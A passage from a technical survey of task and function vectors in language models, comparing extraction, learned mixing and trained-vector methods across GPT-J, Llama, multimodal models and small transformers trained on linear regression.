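Some of the 448 heads will look helpful by luck, and comparing each head with the maximum over all heads accounts for this. With enough prompts, however, even a tiny effect would pass the test, so it can show that a head has some effect but not that the head is worth including.

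The ranking and the injection test both show only whether the heads' outputs can restore behaviour. Finding out whether the model depends on these heads would require disabling them while the correct demonstrations are in the prompt.

### What the vector contains

Todd and colleagues applied the logit lens to each function vector. For many tasks, the top words are possible answers. The capitals vector in GPT-J gives "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", and the past-tense vector gives "received" and "changed". The antonym vector gives words related to opposition, such as "counterpart" and "negate", while the French vector gives mostly meaningless fragments.

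As with Hendel and colleagues' vectors, readable words are a poor predictor of whether a vector works. The French vector is effective despite its unreadable words. The sentiment vector is one of the four with little effect, even though "positive" and "negative" top its list.

A new vector that matches the original's probabilities for only the 100 most likely words usually does much worse than the original. Todd and colleagues also built vectors that match the probabilities of all the roughly 50,000 words in the vocabulary.

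| Task | Original vector (%) | Matches top 100 words (%) | Matches all words (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 48.2 | 4.8 | 39.6 |
| Capitalization | 70.5 | 5.7 | 51.5 |
| Capitals | 83.2 | 58.1 | 29.0 |
| English to French | 44.7 | 4.8 | 42.0 |
| Past tense | 19.7 | 4.4 | 6.8 |
| Plurals | 47.0 | 23.3 | 27.4 |

Todd and colleagues conclude that the function vector contains information beyond the words it promotes. The top-100 results support this well for antonyms, capitalization and French.

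The results from matching all words are harder to interpret. A hidden state in GPT-J has only 4,096 numbers, so 50,000 word probabilities should nearly determine its direction. A perfect match would reproduce the original vector except for its length and its average value, which the output step ignores. The remaining gap in accuracy may reflect a wrong length or small errors in the fit rather than information missing from the word probabilities. Either problem might also explain why, for capitals, matching all words works worse than matching 100.

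Another test compares the words the vector promotes by itself with those that become more likely after injection. When the query is "South Africa", the capitals vector raises the log probability of "Pret", the start of "Pretoria", by 4.7 and that of "London" by only 1.3. Other South African cities also gain more than "London" does. The vector therefore steers the model towards answers to the particular query rather than towards capital cities in general.

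Injection accuracy misses some of these effects. With the French vector, GPT-J gives the wrong answer for "wolf", but the log probability of "lou", the start of "loup", rises by 6.3.

### Adding and subtracting tasks

If function vectors encode the parts of a task separately, it should be possible to build a new task from old ones. Take the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". One task is to copy the first item, another is to copy the last, and a third is to give the capital of the first. Todd and colleagues combined the three vectors to get the capital of the last item:

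$$v_{\text{last capital}} = v_{\text{last copy}} + v_{\text{first capital}} - v_{\text{first copy}}$$

If each vector is the sum of a position part and an operation part, the parts for "first" and "copy" cancel, leaving "last" and "capital". The table compares this combined vector with one extracted directly from demonstrations of the new task. Each cell gives accuracy with demonstrations, with the direct vector and with the combined vector, over all queries, including those the model cannot answer in context.

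| Operation on the last item | GPT-J (%) | Llama 2 13B (%) | Llama 2 70B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 32 / 15 / 60 | 86 / 73 / 37 | 81 / 91 / 94 |
| English to French | 45 / 16 / 6 | 75 / 32 / 12 | 84 / 13 / 17 |
| Past tense | 89 / 18 / 29 | 96 / 22 / 24 | 98 / 93 / 94 |
| Company behind a product | 35 / 30 / 41 | 47 / 44 / 60 | 49 / 34 / 34 |

Across the eight operations tested, the combined vector beats the direct one on seven in GPT-J, four in Llama 2 13B and six in Llama 2 70B. This is good evidence that position and operation are at least partly separable. But some of the wins are over weak direct vectors, and French fails in every model.

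The most surprising result is for capitals in GPT-J, where the combined vector does almost twice as well as ten demonstrations. GPT-J can evidently find the last country's capital, but demonstrations of that task don't reliably make it do so. A direct vector has the same weakness because its head outputs come from those demonstrations. Combining vectors doesn't always improve accuracy, since in Llama 2 13B, where demonstrations work well, the combined vector is much worse than the direct one.

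### Vectors from instructions

Function vectors can also be extracted from prompts that state the task, such as "Map a country to its capital city", instead of demonstrating it. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* extends the method to such instructions and tests whether the model uses the same heads for them as for demonstrations.

The researchers asked Llama-3.1-405B to write a large set of instructions for each of about 50 tasks, and kept the five that worked best for each model. They averaged each head's output over prompts with these instructions, and ranked the heads by how much each average helped when uninformative text replaced the instruction. In the best models, the resulting vectors raised accuracy on bare queries from below 20 percent to above 50 percent.

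The heads selected using instructions mostly differ from those selected using demonstrations. The two top-20 lists share seven heads in each of the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, and four in each version of Llama-3.1-8B. Two random sets of 20 heads would share fewer than one on average, so the overlap, though small, is well above chance.

The effects are also spread across more heads with instructions. In these four models, the mean effect of the top 20 heads is 2.2 to 4.8 times as large with demonstrations as with instructions. When many heads have small effects of similar size, a cut-off at 20 is more arbitrary, which alone could reduce the overlap.

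The choice of baseline may also contribute. Shuffled demonstrations still provide the answer format and the set of labels, so heads that carry only this information score low. A Wikipedia passage provides neither, so the same heads could rank highly for instructions. Another of the paper's three baselines, an instruction for a different task, does indicate that there is a task. The top heads are similar across the three baselines, but all three baselines differ from shuffled demonstrations.

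To test whether the two sets of heads are interchangeable, the researchers built one vector from the outputs of the instruction heads on prompts with demonstrations, and another from the outputs of the demonstration heads on prompts with instructions. Both vectors performed worse than the originals, but the drop was usually smaller for the instruction heads. The instruction heads thus seem to play a minor part when the prompt contains demonstrations, while the demonstration heads seem to contribute less when it contains an instruction.

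Injecting both vectors together usually works better than injecting either alone, possibly because they contain different information. But some of the benefit comes from the injection being stronger, since adding the same vector twice works about as well in some models. The paper does not establish how much of the benefit this explains.

In three base models, an instruction vector from the instruction-tuned version also raised accuracy considerably, about as much as it did in the tuned model. These base models can apparently respond to such a vector even though they are worse than the tuned models at producing one from an instruction. In the two small Llama-3.2 base models, the transferred vector had little effect or slightly lowered accuracy.

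*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* concludes that instructions and demonstrations don't produce a common task representation through function vectors. They could still lead to the same encoding after the heads have acted, for example in later feed-forward outputs. The paper's limitations section includes the possibility that a common representation exists but the method didn't find it.

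### Visual relations

*Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (Fu, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to two models that process images and text, OpenFlamingo-4B and Qwen3-VL-4B. A prompt contains four images, each with the name of one object as the question and the name of another as the answer. The two objects have the same relation in every image, such as "above" or "carrying". The model then has to name the object that has this relation to a given object in a fifth image.

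In the uninformative prompts, Fu and colleagues pair each of four images with an answer that illustrates a different relation. These prompts keep the format and real objects from the images, and lack only a consistent relation. They also rank the heads separately for each relation, so that specialised heads aren't at a disadvantage. Accuracy peaks at 6 to 12 heads and then declines as more are added, which they attribute to noise from less informative heads.

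The extracted vectors improve accuracy only modestly over the query alone. On artificial images with new objects, accuracy with the vectors is 11 percent in OpenFlamingo and 23.3 percent in Qwen3-VL, compared with 9.4 and 21.3 percent with demonstrations. These models barely learn the relations from demonstrations, so the heads' average outputs may contain little information about them. Training the Qwen3-VL vectors further on 1,000 examples raises accuracy to 72.2 percent. This is more than three times the accuracy with demonstrations, so the trained vectors are weak evidence of what the model had encoded from the demonstrations.

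Fu and colleagues also blend vectors to represent diagonal relations, such as "above left", for which they have no vector. They first show the model one example with objects $x_1$ and $y_1$, and measure how likely each of the four basic vectors makes the right answer. The blend gives more weight to the vectors that do better:

$$v = \sum_t w_t v_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{P(y_1 \mid x_1, v_t)}{\sum_{t'} P(y_1 \mid x_1, v_{t'})}$$

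On new images, the blend reaches 16.8 percent in OpenFlamingo and 45.1 percent in Qwen3-VL, while prompts with four demonstrations reach 8.1 and 28.7 percent. The blend is more flexible than a fixed sum because the example determines the weights. But an "above" vector alone might also find an object that is above and to the left. The comparison with prompts doesn't rule this out, but a comparison with the best single vector could.

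### Negation

*Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (Yanaka and Yamamoto, 2026) uses function vectors on two tasks that require more grammar than word pairs do. One is finding the negation word in a sentence, and the other is finding its scope, the part of the sentence it negates. In "I do not call customer service often", the negation word is "not" and its scope is "call customer service often".

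Function vectors work well for finding the negation word, with accuracy of about 90 percent in GPT-J and 80 percent in Qwen3-4B. For finding the scope of the negation, accuracy ranges from 0 to 50 percent, depending on the model and the output format. As in the original experiments, the test includes only queries that the model answers correctly when given ten demonstrations.

The success on negation words does not establish that the vector encodes negation. The sentences contain only three negation words, "not", "no" and "n't", so a vector that mainly promotes "not" could score well. With ten demonstrations, the two models answer 62.0 and 64.3 percent of all queries correctly, while a simple baseline gets 64.7 percent, so a vector could reproduce the models' answers without encoding negation.

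Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest that scope is harder either because the answer contains several words or because the models haven't learned the concept from the demonstrations. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the function vector still has little effect in GPT-J in a format where the answer is only the last word of the scope.

Yanaka and Yamamoto also tested Hendel and colleagues' method, which replaces the whole hidden state, and found that it works better for scope in both models. The whole state may contain scope information that the selected heads lack, for example from feed-forward networks or from heads that rank low when patched alone. They also point out that replacement can overwrite what earlier layers have computed, while adding a vector leaves it in place. The two methods differ in both the vector and how it is injected, so the comparison can't separate these explanations.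 Subtracting a baseline from the whole-state vector and adding the result would help, because only the vector would then differ between the methods.

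## Learning the vector or its mixing weights

A function vector gives every selected head the same weight and ignores the others. Replacement, subtraction and PCA also use fixed rules to turn activations into a vector. Several groups have instead used gradient descent to learn part of the rule. They freeze the model's weights and train extra parameters so that the model answers labelled examples correctly. Some train about a hundred parameters, while others train every coordinate of the vector. Training usually raises accuracy, but it makes it harder to tell whether the model formed the encoding from the demonstrations or the training supplied it.

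### From four numbers per layer to a whole vector

The state vector, from *In-Context Learning State Vector* (2024), is still close to the fixed recipes. *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning* (Saglam, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an average of activations at a prompt's separator tokens, such as the arrows, with the average then refined. The refinement doesn't fit anything to labelled examples, and *Distributional Alignment* counts the method as training-free. In that paper's classification tests, the state vector did about as well as replacement, with 70.2 percent against 69.4 in LLaMA-2-13B and 70.4 against 70.8 in LLaMA-3.1-8B.

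Li and colleagues (a different group from the one behind the state vector) train four numbers per layer. They run the model on each demonstration separately, with its label, and record what the attention heads and the feed-forward network add to the last token in every layer. Averaging over the demonstrations gives $\bar a_\ell$ and $\bar m_\ell$. In the zero-shot run, they mix these averages with the query's own outputs at every token $t$:

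$$r_\ell^t = r_{\ell-1}^t + (\lambda_\ell^a \bar a_\ell + \beta_\ell^a a_\ell^t) + (\lambda_\ell^m \bar m_\ell + \beta_\ell^m m_\ell^t)$$

Here $r_\ell^t$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$, and $a_\ell^t$ and $m_\ell^t$ are the outputs the model computes for the query itself. Setting every $\lambda$ to 0 and every $\beta$ to 1 gives an ordinary zero-shot run. Li and colleagues start from $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\beta = 1$, then fit these values on the same demonstrations, usually five per class, while adding a little noise to the hidden states. They train four values per layer, or 128 for the 32 layers of Llama-2-7B.

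The model never processes two demonstrations together in this procedure, so the averages can't contain information that comes only from comparing demonstrations.

Li and colleagues compared their method with others on nine text-classification tasks in Llama-2-7B. The table shows four of the tasks and the average over all nine.

| Method | SST-2 (%) | SST-5 (%) | DBPedia (%) | Subj (%) | Nine-task average (%) |
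|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare query | 83.0 | 27.0 | 72.0 | 51.4 | 58.1 |
| Random noise in place of the averages | 49.9 | 20.6 | 7.3 | 49.6 | 34.6 |
| PCA across all layers | 86.3 | 33.5 | 73.6 | 56.6 | 64.4 |
| Replacement | 81.4 | 26.0 | 89.5 | 58.6 | 66.2 |
| Learned mixing | 87.7 | 39.1 | 90.2 | 73.8 | 75.1 |
| Demonstrations in the prompt | 94.4 | 41.7 | 96.6 | 52.6 | 76.4 |

Learned mixing recovers 93 percent of the average gain from demonstrations, compared with 44 percent for replacement and 35 percent for PCA. Replacement's average lead over PCA depends heavily on which tasks are included. Replacement leads by 16 points on DBPedia, where the model sorts short descriptions into 14 topics, but PCA does better on the sentiment tasks SST-2 and SST-5, where replacement leaves the model slightly less accurate than with the query alone.

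The result also holds in a newer model. In Llama-3-8B, the nine task scores average 72.2 percent both for learned mixing and for demonstrations, compared with 53.5 percent on the bare query. (The paper gives averages of 81.2 and 81.3 percent, apparently because it divided the sums of nine scores by eight.)

The random-noise row shows that the averages are better than noise, but not that they encode the task. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 would have removed the noise and restored the bare-query accuracy of 58.1 percent, so a score of 34.6 percent means that the fitting went badly.

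Two other comparisons indicate that much of the gain comes from fitting $\lambda$ and $\beta$. When Li and colleagues restricted the method to adding the averages, with $\lambda$ positive and $\beta$ fixed at 1, accuracy fell from 75.1 to 63.6 percent, below that of replacement. When *Distributional Alignment* tested the method with default values, it beat the bare query by only 2.9 points in LLaMA-3.1-8B and 1.2 points in LLaMA-2-13B. Some of the gain may come from $\beta$, which rescales the model's own outputs and needs no demonstrations. Fitting $\beta$ with $\lambda$ fixed at 0 would measure this contribution.

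Saglam and colleagues train one weight per attention head. Where the function vector sums selected heads from all layers, their method builds a separate vector for each layer $\ell$ from all of that layer's heads:

$$v_\ell^t = \sum_j \omega_{\ell j}\, \bar a_{\ell j}^{\,t}$$

As before, $\bar a_{\ell j}^{\,t}$ is the average output of head $j$ over prompts that demonstrate task $t$. GPT-J has 448 heads, so it needs 448 weights per task. Saglam and colleagues fit these weights on prompts with shuffled labels, so the model has to get the pairing of inputs and labels from the added vectors. GPT-J's average accuracy on bare queries from 15 tasks is 3.2 percent without a vector, 24.5 with the function vector, 25.2 with the state vector, 26.3 with replacement, 31.1 with PCA and 41.2 with learned head weights.

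The extra accuracy requires more data and computation. Saglam and colleagues collected 10,000 examples per task and trained for about 120,000 steps, whereas Todd and colleagues averaged head outputs over 100 prompts. Learned weights were also less accurate than the function vector on one of the 15 tasks, picking out the name of a place, with 27.3 percent accuracy compared with 37.9 percent.

Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, don't use demonstrations at all. They add a vector $\theta$ to the hidden state and adjust all its coordinates to minimise

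$$-\log p(y \mid x, \theta)$$

for queries $x$ with correct answers $y$. In Llama-3.1-8B, this means training 4,096 numbers. The table gives average accuracy over seven tasks, three of them word tasks from Todd and colleagues and four classification tasks. Eight demonstrations in the prompt give slightly less than 80 percent.

| Where the vector goes | Replacement (%) | Function vector (%) | Trained vector (%) |
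|---|---|---|---|
| Last token, layer 16 | 37.8 | 37.3 | 83.5 |
| Fourth token, layer 16 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 78.4 |
| Last five tokens, layer 16 | 18.0 | 31.9 | 86.4 |
| Last token, every fourth layer | 19.2 | 6.1 | 82.4 |
| Last five tokens, every fourth layer | 18.2 | 0.4 | 51.4 |
| Last token, layer 16, with demonstrations | 56.1 | 74.8 | 84.6 |

Fixing the layer at 16 puts the extracted vectors at a disadvantage, because their success depends strongly on the layer. But the trained vector also did better at every other layer, and it still had some effect in late layers, where the extracted vectors had almost none.

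### Finding an encoding or writing one in

Suppose an extracted vector scores 40 percent on a task and a trained one scores 80 percent. The demonstrations may have produced a good encoding of the task that the extraction method captured poorly, for example because it used the wrong layer or included too much noise. Or the demonstrations may have produced no better encoding than the extracted vector, and training found a different input that makes the later layers do the task.

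A high score after training shows that the later layers can do the task when they receive a suitable vector at that token. It doesn't show that the model forms such a vector there when given demonstrations. Extraction tests both claims together, so a failure could mean that either claim is false or that the extraction method is poor.

Yang, Cho and colleagues see training the vector as an advantage because the quality of the model's own states no longer limits it. This freedom is reasonable for measuring what a model can do, but it makes the vector weaker evidence about what the model does in context. Their vector works almost as well at the fourth token of the prompt as at the last one, but the fourth token could be any word of the query, so it would be odd to conclude that the model normally stores its task encoding there. They also present the method as a form of fine-tuning. On SST-2,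 it reaches 92.9 percent, compared with 91.6 for a small LoRA update, which changes the model's weights, and 85.7 for prefix tuning, which trains extra vectors for the attention heads to read.

Training fewer numbers limits how much task information the training itself can add. Li and colleagues' 128 numbers can only rescale vectors that come from the demonstrations or the query, whereas a vector with 4,096 trainable coordinates can point in any direction. But even a small set of numbers can contain information about the task. When Li and colleagues plotted their fitted numbers without the averaged activations, different tasks formed separate clusters.

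In another comparison, Saglam and colleagues used a small GPT-2 model that other researchers had trained to predict the values of numerical functions from examples. They tested it on prompts longer than any in its training, where its in-context learning breaks down. Their method restored good predictions with 96 head weights, while LoRA brought no notable improvement with about 196,000 trained parameters. They conclude that the benefit comes from encoding the task and not from fine-tuning. But they attribute LoRA's failure to its dependence on position information that the model never learned. This weakens their argument, because that dependence has little to do with whether the head weights extract an existing task encoding or create one.

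A more direct control applies the fitted mixing weights to unseen demonstrations. If the weights only specify how to combine activations, they should also work on activations from new demonstrations. Li and colleagues' weights passed this test on an artificial task in which the model had to label random strings A, random symbols B and random numbers C. They reached 86.5 percent with the original demonstrations and 86.4 percent with new ones.

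But passing this test is weak evidence, because averages from different demonstrations of one task are nearly alike. On the same artificial task, the model reached only 66.2 percent with demonstrations in the prompt, so the fitting must have added something the model didn't get, or didn't use, from the examples. Fitting the numbers on some tasks and applying them unchanged to others would be a stricter test, since any information specific to the new task would have to come from the activations.

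When Li and colleagues paired the demonstrations with random labels before averaging their activations, accuracy barely changed, but the method stopped working when they used random labels for the fitting. The method therefore seems to learn how inputs pair with labels mainly during the fitting. The averages may contribute the format, the kind of text and the set of labels, while the model's existing knowledge may supply the rest.

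Training a vector on a meaningless task would be a control similar to the randomly reassigned colours that revealed the problem with Nadaf's decoder. For example, an experimenter could randomly assign common nouns to the labels A and B, train a vector on some of the nouns and test it on the same ones. The model can't have learned this assignment from its training text. If the trained vector still produces the right labels, then success on a real task is weak evidence that the model had already formed a representation of that task.

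A trained vector that outperforms the demonstrations is a warning sign, though not a conclusive one. Learned mixing beats the demonstrations on Subj by 21 points, but plain replacement also beats them there, by 6 points, even though it fits only the choice of layer. Demonstrations can mislead a model in ways that a vector avoids, as on Hendel and colleagues' next-letter task.

The last kind of control compares the injected run with an ordinary in-context run. In the experiment with numerical functions, Saglam and colleagues compared the last hidden states on long prompts with those at the length where the model works well. For linear functions, the divergence between the two distributions was 1.10 without a vector, 0.65 with the function vector, and 0.30 with the best learned weights. The learned weights seem to bring the model closer to its normal working state. But the comparison pools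 the states from all prompts, so the two distributions could match even if the states for individual prompts did not.

Yang, Lin and colleagues asked whether one extraction method can detect an encoding that another detects. They used small models with known tasks, which offer a cleaner setting.

### How a trained vector acts

Yang, Cho and colleagues also traced the effect of their vectors through the layers above the injection. An attention head determines how much to read from each token, and then transforms what it reads with two matrices, $W_V$ and $W_O$, which together are called its OV circuit. Adding $\theta$ to the last token's state adds a term to the output of every later head that reads this token:

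$$c\, W_O^\top W_V\, \theta$$

Here $c$ is the head's attention weight on the last token. To test whether these terms explain the vector's effect, Yang, Cho and colleagues summed $W_O^\top W_V \theta$ over all later heads, rescaled the sum to the length of $\theta$ and injected it in place of $\theta$. They also added $\theta$ to the final state, which made little difference. The reconstruction restored much of the accuracy gain, while a similar one based on feed-forward networks restored much less.

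A trained vector acts mostly through a small share of the attention heads. Yang, Cho and colleagues scored each head by multiplying the size of its output by the sensitivity of the right answer's probability to that output. Disabling the top 10 percent of heads reduced accuracy far more than disabling a random 10 percent. Many of the top heads are in the layers just after the injection, and a second group is in the final layers. They attend more to the last tokens of the prompt than other heads do. An ordinary in-context run, without the trained vector, might use different heads.

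The rest of the analysis uses SST-2 and asks how the vector changes on its way to the output. Yang, Cho and colleagues injected many slightly perturbed copies of $\theta$ and fitted a single matrix $W$ that maps the injected vector to the change in the final state. They then split the matrix into a rotation $Q$ and a stretch $\Sigma$:

$$W = Q\Sigma$$

For vectors injected in early layers, the rotation matters most. The logit lens decodes these vectors into unrelated words, but after the rotation it decodes them into words related to the task. Vectors for late layers already point towards the labels, so the remaining layers mostly change their length. The rotation could explain why extracted vectors such as GPT-J's French function vector can work even though their top words are meaningless, since the logit lens skips the layers that would rotate them towards the output words. The matrix comes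 from perturbed copies of one vector, so the result supports a linear description only near that vector.

To check the matrix, they used it to construct a new vector that should raise the scores of both "positive" and "negative". At most layers, this vector worked about as well as the trained one. The construction uses no information about which reviews are positive, and the model can already judge a review's sentiment, so for SST-2 a vector may have to do little more than tell the model which two labels to choose between.

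Yang, Cho and colleagues found similar evidence when they trained a vector on SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, and applied it to six other tasks. Accuracy was at most 1.3 percent on five of them and 46.2 percent on RTE, which is similar to SNLI and uses the same labels, "true" and "false". The RTE score is no better than guessing between two labels, so the vector seems to have transferred the labels but not the rule.

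Some trained vectors, however, are more than a list of labels. Adding a vector for English to French to one for masculine to feminine gave a vector that turned "actor" into "actrice" and did better on such words than demonstrations of the combined task. The summed vector must at least steer the model to a French word that fits the query.

### Comparing the whole output distribution

Accuracy can't distinguish a vector that reproduces in-context learning from one that gets the same answers in another way. *Distributional Alignment* proposes to compare all the label probabilities instead. For demonstrations $Z$ and an extraction method $f$, the measure is

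$$d_{\text{NTP}}(f; Z) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[ D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\text{icl}}(\cdot \mid x, Z) \,\|\, P_{\text{tv}}(\cdot \mid x, f(Z))\big) \Big]$$

$P_{\text{icl}}$ is the model's distribution over the labels when the prompt includes demonstrations, and $P_{\text{tv}}$ is its distribution when it has the query and the vector but no demonstrations. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ between the two distributions is zero when they are equal.

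For example, suppose a model with demonstrations gives "positive" a probability of 0.70 and "negative" 0.30. One vector produces probabilities of 0.65 and 0.35, and another produces 0.99 and 0.01. Both vectors lead the model to answer "positive", so they have the same accuracy on this query. The divergence is about 0.006 for the first vector and 0.78 for the second, because the second makes the model much more certain than the demonstrations did.

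Across four datasets and two models, vectors with lower divergence generally had higher accuracy, and most of the correlations were stronger than 0.6 in magnitude. Divergence is therefore useful for choosing a method without labelled test data. However, it can disagree with accuracy. In Llama-2-7B, demonstrations leave the model close to guessing on Subj, so a vector that reproduced their effect perfectly would also score close to guessing. Learned mixing reaches 73.8 percent, so it would have a higher divergence than that vector despite being more accurate. Ranking it lower is correct if the aim is to find what the model formed in context.

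A low divergence is still only a necessary condition. Two quite different hidden states can produce the same label probabilities, and the method that the paper derives from its measure illustrates the problem. It works on the final hidden state, where no layers remain to carry out a task. Using 256 unlabelled queries, it fits a matrix $W$ that predicts the change due to the demonstrations from the state on the bare query:

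$$\min_W \sum_x \big\|h_{\text{icl}}(x) - h_{\text{zs}}(x) - W h_{\text{zs}}(x)\big\|^2 + \lambda \|W\|^2$$

The last term keeps the entries of $W$ small. The solution has a closed form, so the method needs no gradient descent. In LLaMA-2-13B, it averages 79.5 percent, compared with 69.4 for replacement and 83.0 for demonstrations. But the vector it adds, $W h_{\text{zs}}(x)$, is different for every query and can contain the answer, so the method doesn't isolate an encoding of the task. The result does show that much of what the model needs for the answer is already in its final state on the bare query.

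The same method can write in information from outside the model, because the matrix follows whichever model's behaviour it is fitted to. Fitting the matrix for Qwen-2.5-7B to the in-context behaviour of the 72-billion-parameter version raised the small model's accuracy on Subj from 66.5 to 90.2 percent, above the 76.0 percent it reaches with its own demonstrations. On TREC, a question-sorting task where the large model does worse in context than the small one, accuracy fell from 84.3 to 71.2 percent.

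### Right answers that the model doesn't give

The divergence above compares probabilities only among the task's labels, so it doesn't measure whether the model would produce a label at all. Ding, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos*, show how much this can matter. They train two vectors per task, using correct answers, and add them to the token embeddings before the first layer. They add the readout vector to the last token of the prompt and to the words that introduce the answer, such as "Answer:", and the context vector to most of the other tokens, including the image in models that also process images.

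They then tested the vectors separately and together in Idefics2, an open model that answers questions about images, using 1,000 new prompts from each of two datasets. They measured how often the first token of the correct answer ranked highest among the task's possible answers, and how often the model generated it. The context vector alone increased the share of prompts on which the correct answer ranked highest by 10 percentage points in VQAv2 and 14 in OK-VQA, but the model generated it on only 0.3 and 10.5 percent of prompts, respectively. The readout vector alone made the model give answers, and the two vectors together gave the best results on both measures.

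In an invented example of how this can happen, the question is about the colour of a kite and the right answer is "red", but the model tends to continue with a formatting symbol instead of an answer.

| Vectors added | P(formatting symbol) | P("blue") | P("red") | Top-ranked answer | Generated token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.02 | blue | formatting symbol |
| Context | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.04 | red | formatting symbol |
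| Readout | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.25 | blue | blue |
| Both | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | red | red |

The context vector corrects the choice between the colours, but the formatting symbol remains far more likely than either. Someone reading only the generated text would see no difference between the first two rows and conclude that the vector contains nothing useful. Extracted vectors could fail in the same way, so a low injection accuracy may mean that a vector has the right information about the task but doesn't make the model start its answer.

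The context vector makes answers depend more on the image, so its effect is not just to favour common answers. On yes/no questions whose correct answer was "no", Idefics2 answered "yes" 45 percent of the time with the readout vector alone and 26 percent with both vectors. Its accuracy on questions whose correct answer was "yes" stayed near 80 percent. Swapping in the wrong image also reduced performance more when the context vector was present.

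Ding and colleagues think that their vectors mainly elicit answers the model already holds. They applied the logit lens to seven checkpoints of models that process images. On 10 to 58 percent of prompts, the right answer ranked first after some late layer but not at the output. With the vectors, the models gave the right answer in 73 to 95 percent of these cases. This is good evidence that training the vectors often elicits existing knowledge, but it doesn't show that the models already encoded the task.

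They also found that vectors trained only on prompts without demonstrations sometimes performed worse when demonstrations were added, although a vector that encodes what demonstrations provide should be roughly redundant when they are present. In LLaVA, another image model, the image captioning score fell from 135 to 11 after a single demonstration, while in Idefics2 it hardly changed. Training on prompts with and without demonstrations prevented the drop.

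Ranking a supplied list of possible answers can't show whether a vector makes the model answer with a colour or in one word, because the list already restricts the answers. Scoring generated text tests this but can miss an improvement in how the model chooses among those answers. An experimenter who records both scores can tell whether a vector fails to convey the kind of answer wanted or fails to favour the correct one.

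## Comparing the methods in small models whose tasks are known

Nobody knows beforehand whether a language model contains a task vector, so when two extraction methods disagree, it is hard to tell which is wrong. Yang and colleagues (not the group that trained its vectors) therefore trained small transformers from scratch on tasks they designed, and compared four extraction methods on these models.

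When the tasks are known, researchers can work out the right answer to every query and the score that guessing would get. They still need other methods to find out whether a model stores the task and, if so, where. They have either forced the model to encode the task in a chosen layer or traced its computation step by step.

### Four extractors on linear regression

In the main experiment, every task is a linear function of six numbers, $f(x) = w \cdot x$, defined by its weights $w$. Yang and colleagues draw $w$ from a mixture of six Gaussian distributions, each centred on a vector with one 1 and five 0s, so a typical function depends mainly on one input. The model has three layers, four attention heads per layer and hidden states of 64 numbers. It was trained on 76.8 million prompts, each with a newly drawn function and up to 63 demonstrations.

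Each vector comes from the hidden state at an output token, read over 50 prompts that demonstrate the same function. It is then injected into a prompt that contains only a new input. When the vector replaces that prompt's hidden state, the mean squared error is about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for guessing. The error is slightly lower when the prompt contains the demonstrations instead.

The known distribution of tasks makes it possible to ask how much of the function the vector contains. A model that behaves as if the weights were $\hat w$ has an average error of $\|w - \hat w\|^2$. Without any information, the best $\hat w$ is the mean $\bar w$ over all tasks, which gives

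$$\mathbb{E}\|w - \bar w\|^2 = \tfrac{5}{6} + 6\sigma^2$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of each weight around its Gaussian's centre. The paper gives this variance as 1/4, but the formula then yields 2.3. A standard deviation of 1/4 yields 1.21, which matches the reported baseline and is probably what the experiment used. On that reading, a vector that identified only the right Gaussian ("mostly the third input") would leave an error of $6\sigma^2$, or about 0.38. The measured error is lower, so the vector seems to contain some information about the exact weights as well.

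The comparison covers four extractors: replacement, the difference from an uninformative context, the principal direction of many differences, and learned mixing. It also covers three prompt formats, in which $z$ is a special symbol with no meaning of its own.

| Prompt format | Where they read the task | Where they inject it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z, x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \ldots$ | the outputs $y$ | the $z$ before the query | all four methods detect it |
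| $x_1, z, y_1, x_2, z, y_2, \ldots$ | the $z$ after each input | the $z$ after the query | none does |
| $z, x_1, z, y_1, x_2, z, y_2, \ldots$ | the outputs $y$ | the first $z$ | none does |

The methods agree on every format, but this is weaker evidence than four independent results would be, because replacement and subtraction are equivalent in the first format, where the baseline equals the state being edited. All four methods also read the same tokens, so they would all miss a task that a model stored elsewhere.

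In the second format, for example, Yang and colleagues examined only the symbols between inputs and outputs, which correspond to the arrow in Hendel and colleagues' prompts. The model might have stored the task at the outputs instead. They did examine the outputs in the third format and found nothing there, but this is only weak evidence about the second format because a separate model was trained for each.

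Learned mixing did slightly worse than the other three methods. Here it fits two numbers per layer, six in all, which weight the state from the demonstrations against the state from the query. If the query state is the edited symbol's own state, then replacement is one setting of these six numbers, and the best fit can't do worse than replacement on the data used for fitting. The lower score would then come from the fitting procedure. The researchers suspect the starting values, which give the demonstrations a weight of only 0.1.

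The principal direction worked, which is some evidence that they didn't centre the differences, since centring would have removed what all 50 prompts share. When they instead applied PCA to the joined states of all layers, the result was near random. If they used the first format for this, as their description suggests, PCA clearly failed to detect an encoding that the other methods show was present.

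### Depth, attention, context length and averaging

Even in the format that works, detection depends on the model and on how the experimenter samples it. Yang and colleagues trained models with three to eight layers on functions of four to nine inputs. The encoding is strongest in models with three to five layers trained on functions of four to seven inputs, and it is noisy in most other cases. When models with five or six layers are trained on six-input functions, no single layer yields a usable vector, and the error after injection is close to that of guessing. These deeper models still learn the function from demonstrations, so failing to extract a vector doesn't show that they haven't inferred the task.

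The researchers suggest that deeper models approximate the least-squares solution directly, without first storing the task. The effect of width partly fits this explanation. Increasing the hidden state from 64 to 256 numbers weakens the encoding for linear functions and for a variant with a sine, $f(x) = \sin(w \cdot x)$. It strengthens the encoding on a third task, where the model maps a token $x$ to $(ax + b) \bmod 1000$ and must infer which of nine possible combinations of $a$ and $b$ applies. The researchers think this task offers no comparable shortcut, though they didn't look for the shortcut itself.

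Restricting attention gives more direct evidence. In one experiment, each token could attend only to the last three, five or seven tokens. With six inputs and five layers, the encoding faded after the first few demonstrations in an unrestricted model but remained stable in the restricted models. The restricted models made slightly worse in-context predictions. Widening the window improved those predictions but weakened the encoding. A model that can't attend to all the demonstrations has to carry forward a summary of them, which an extractor can find.

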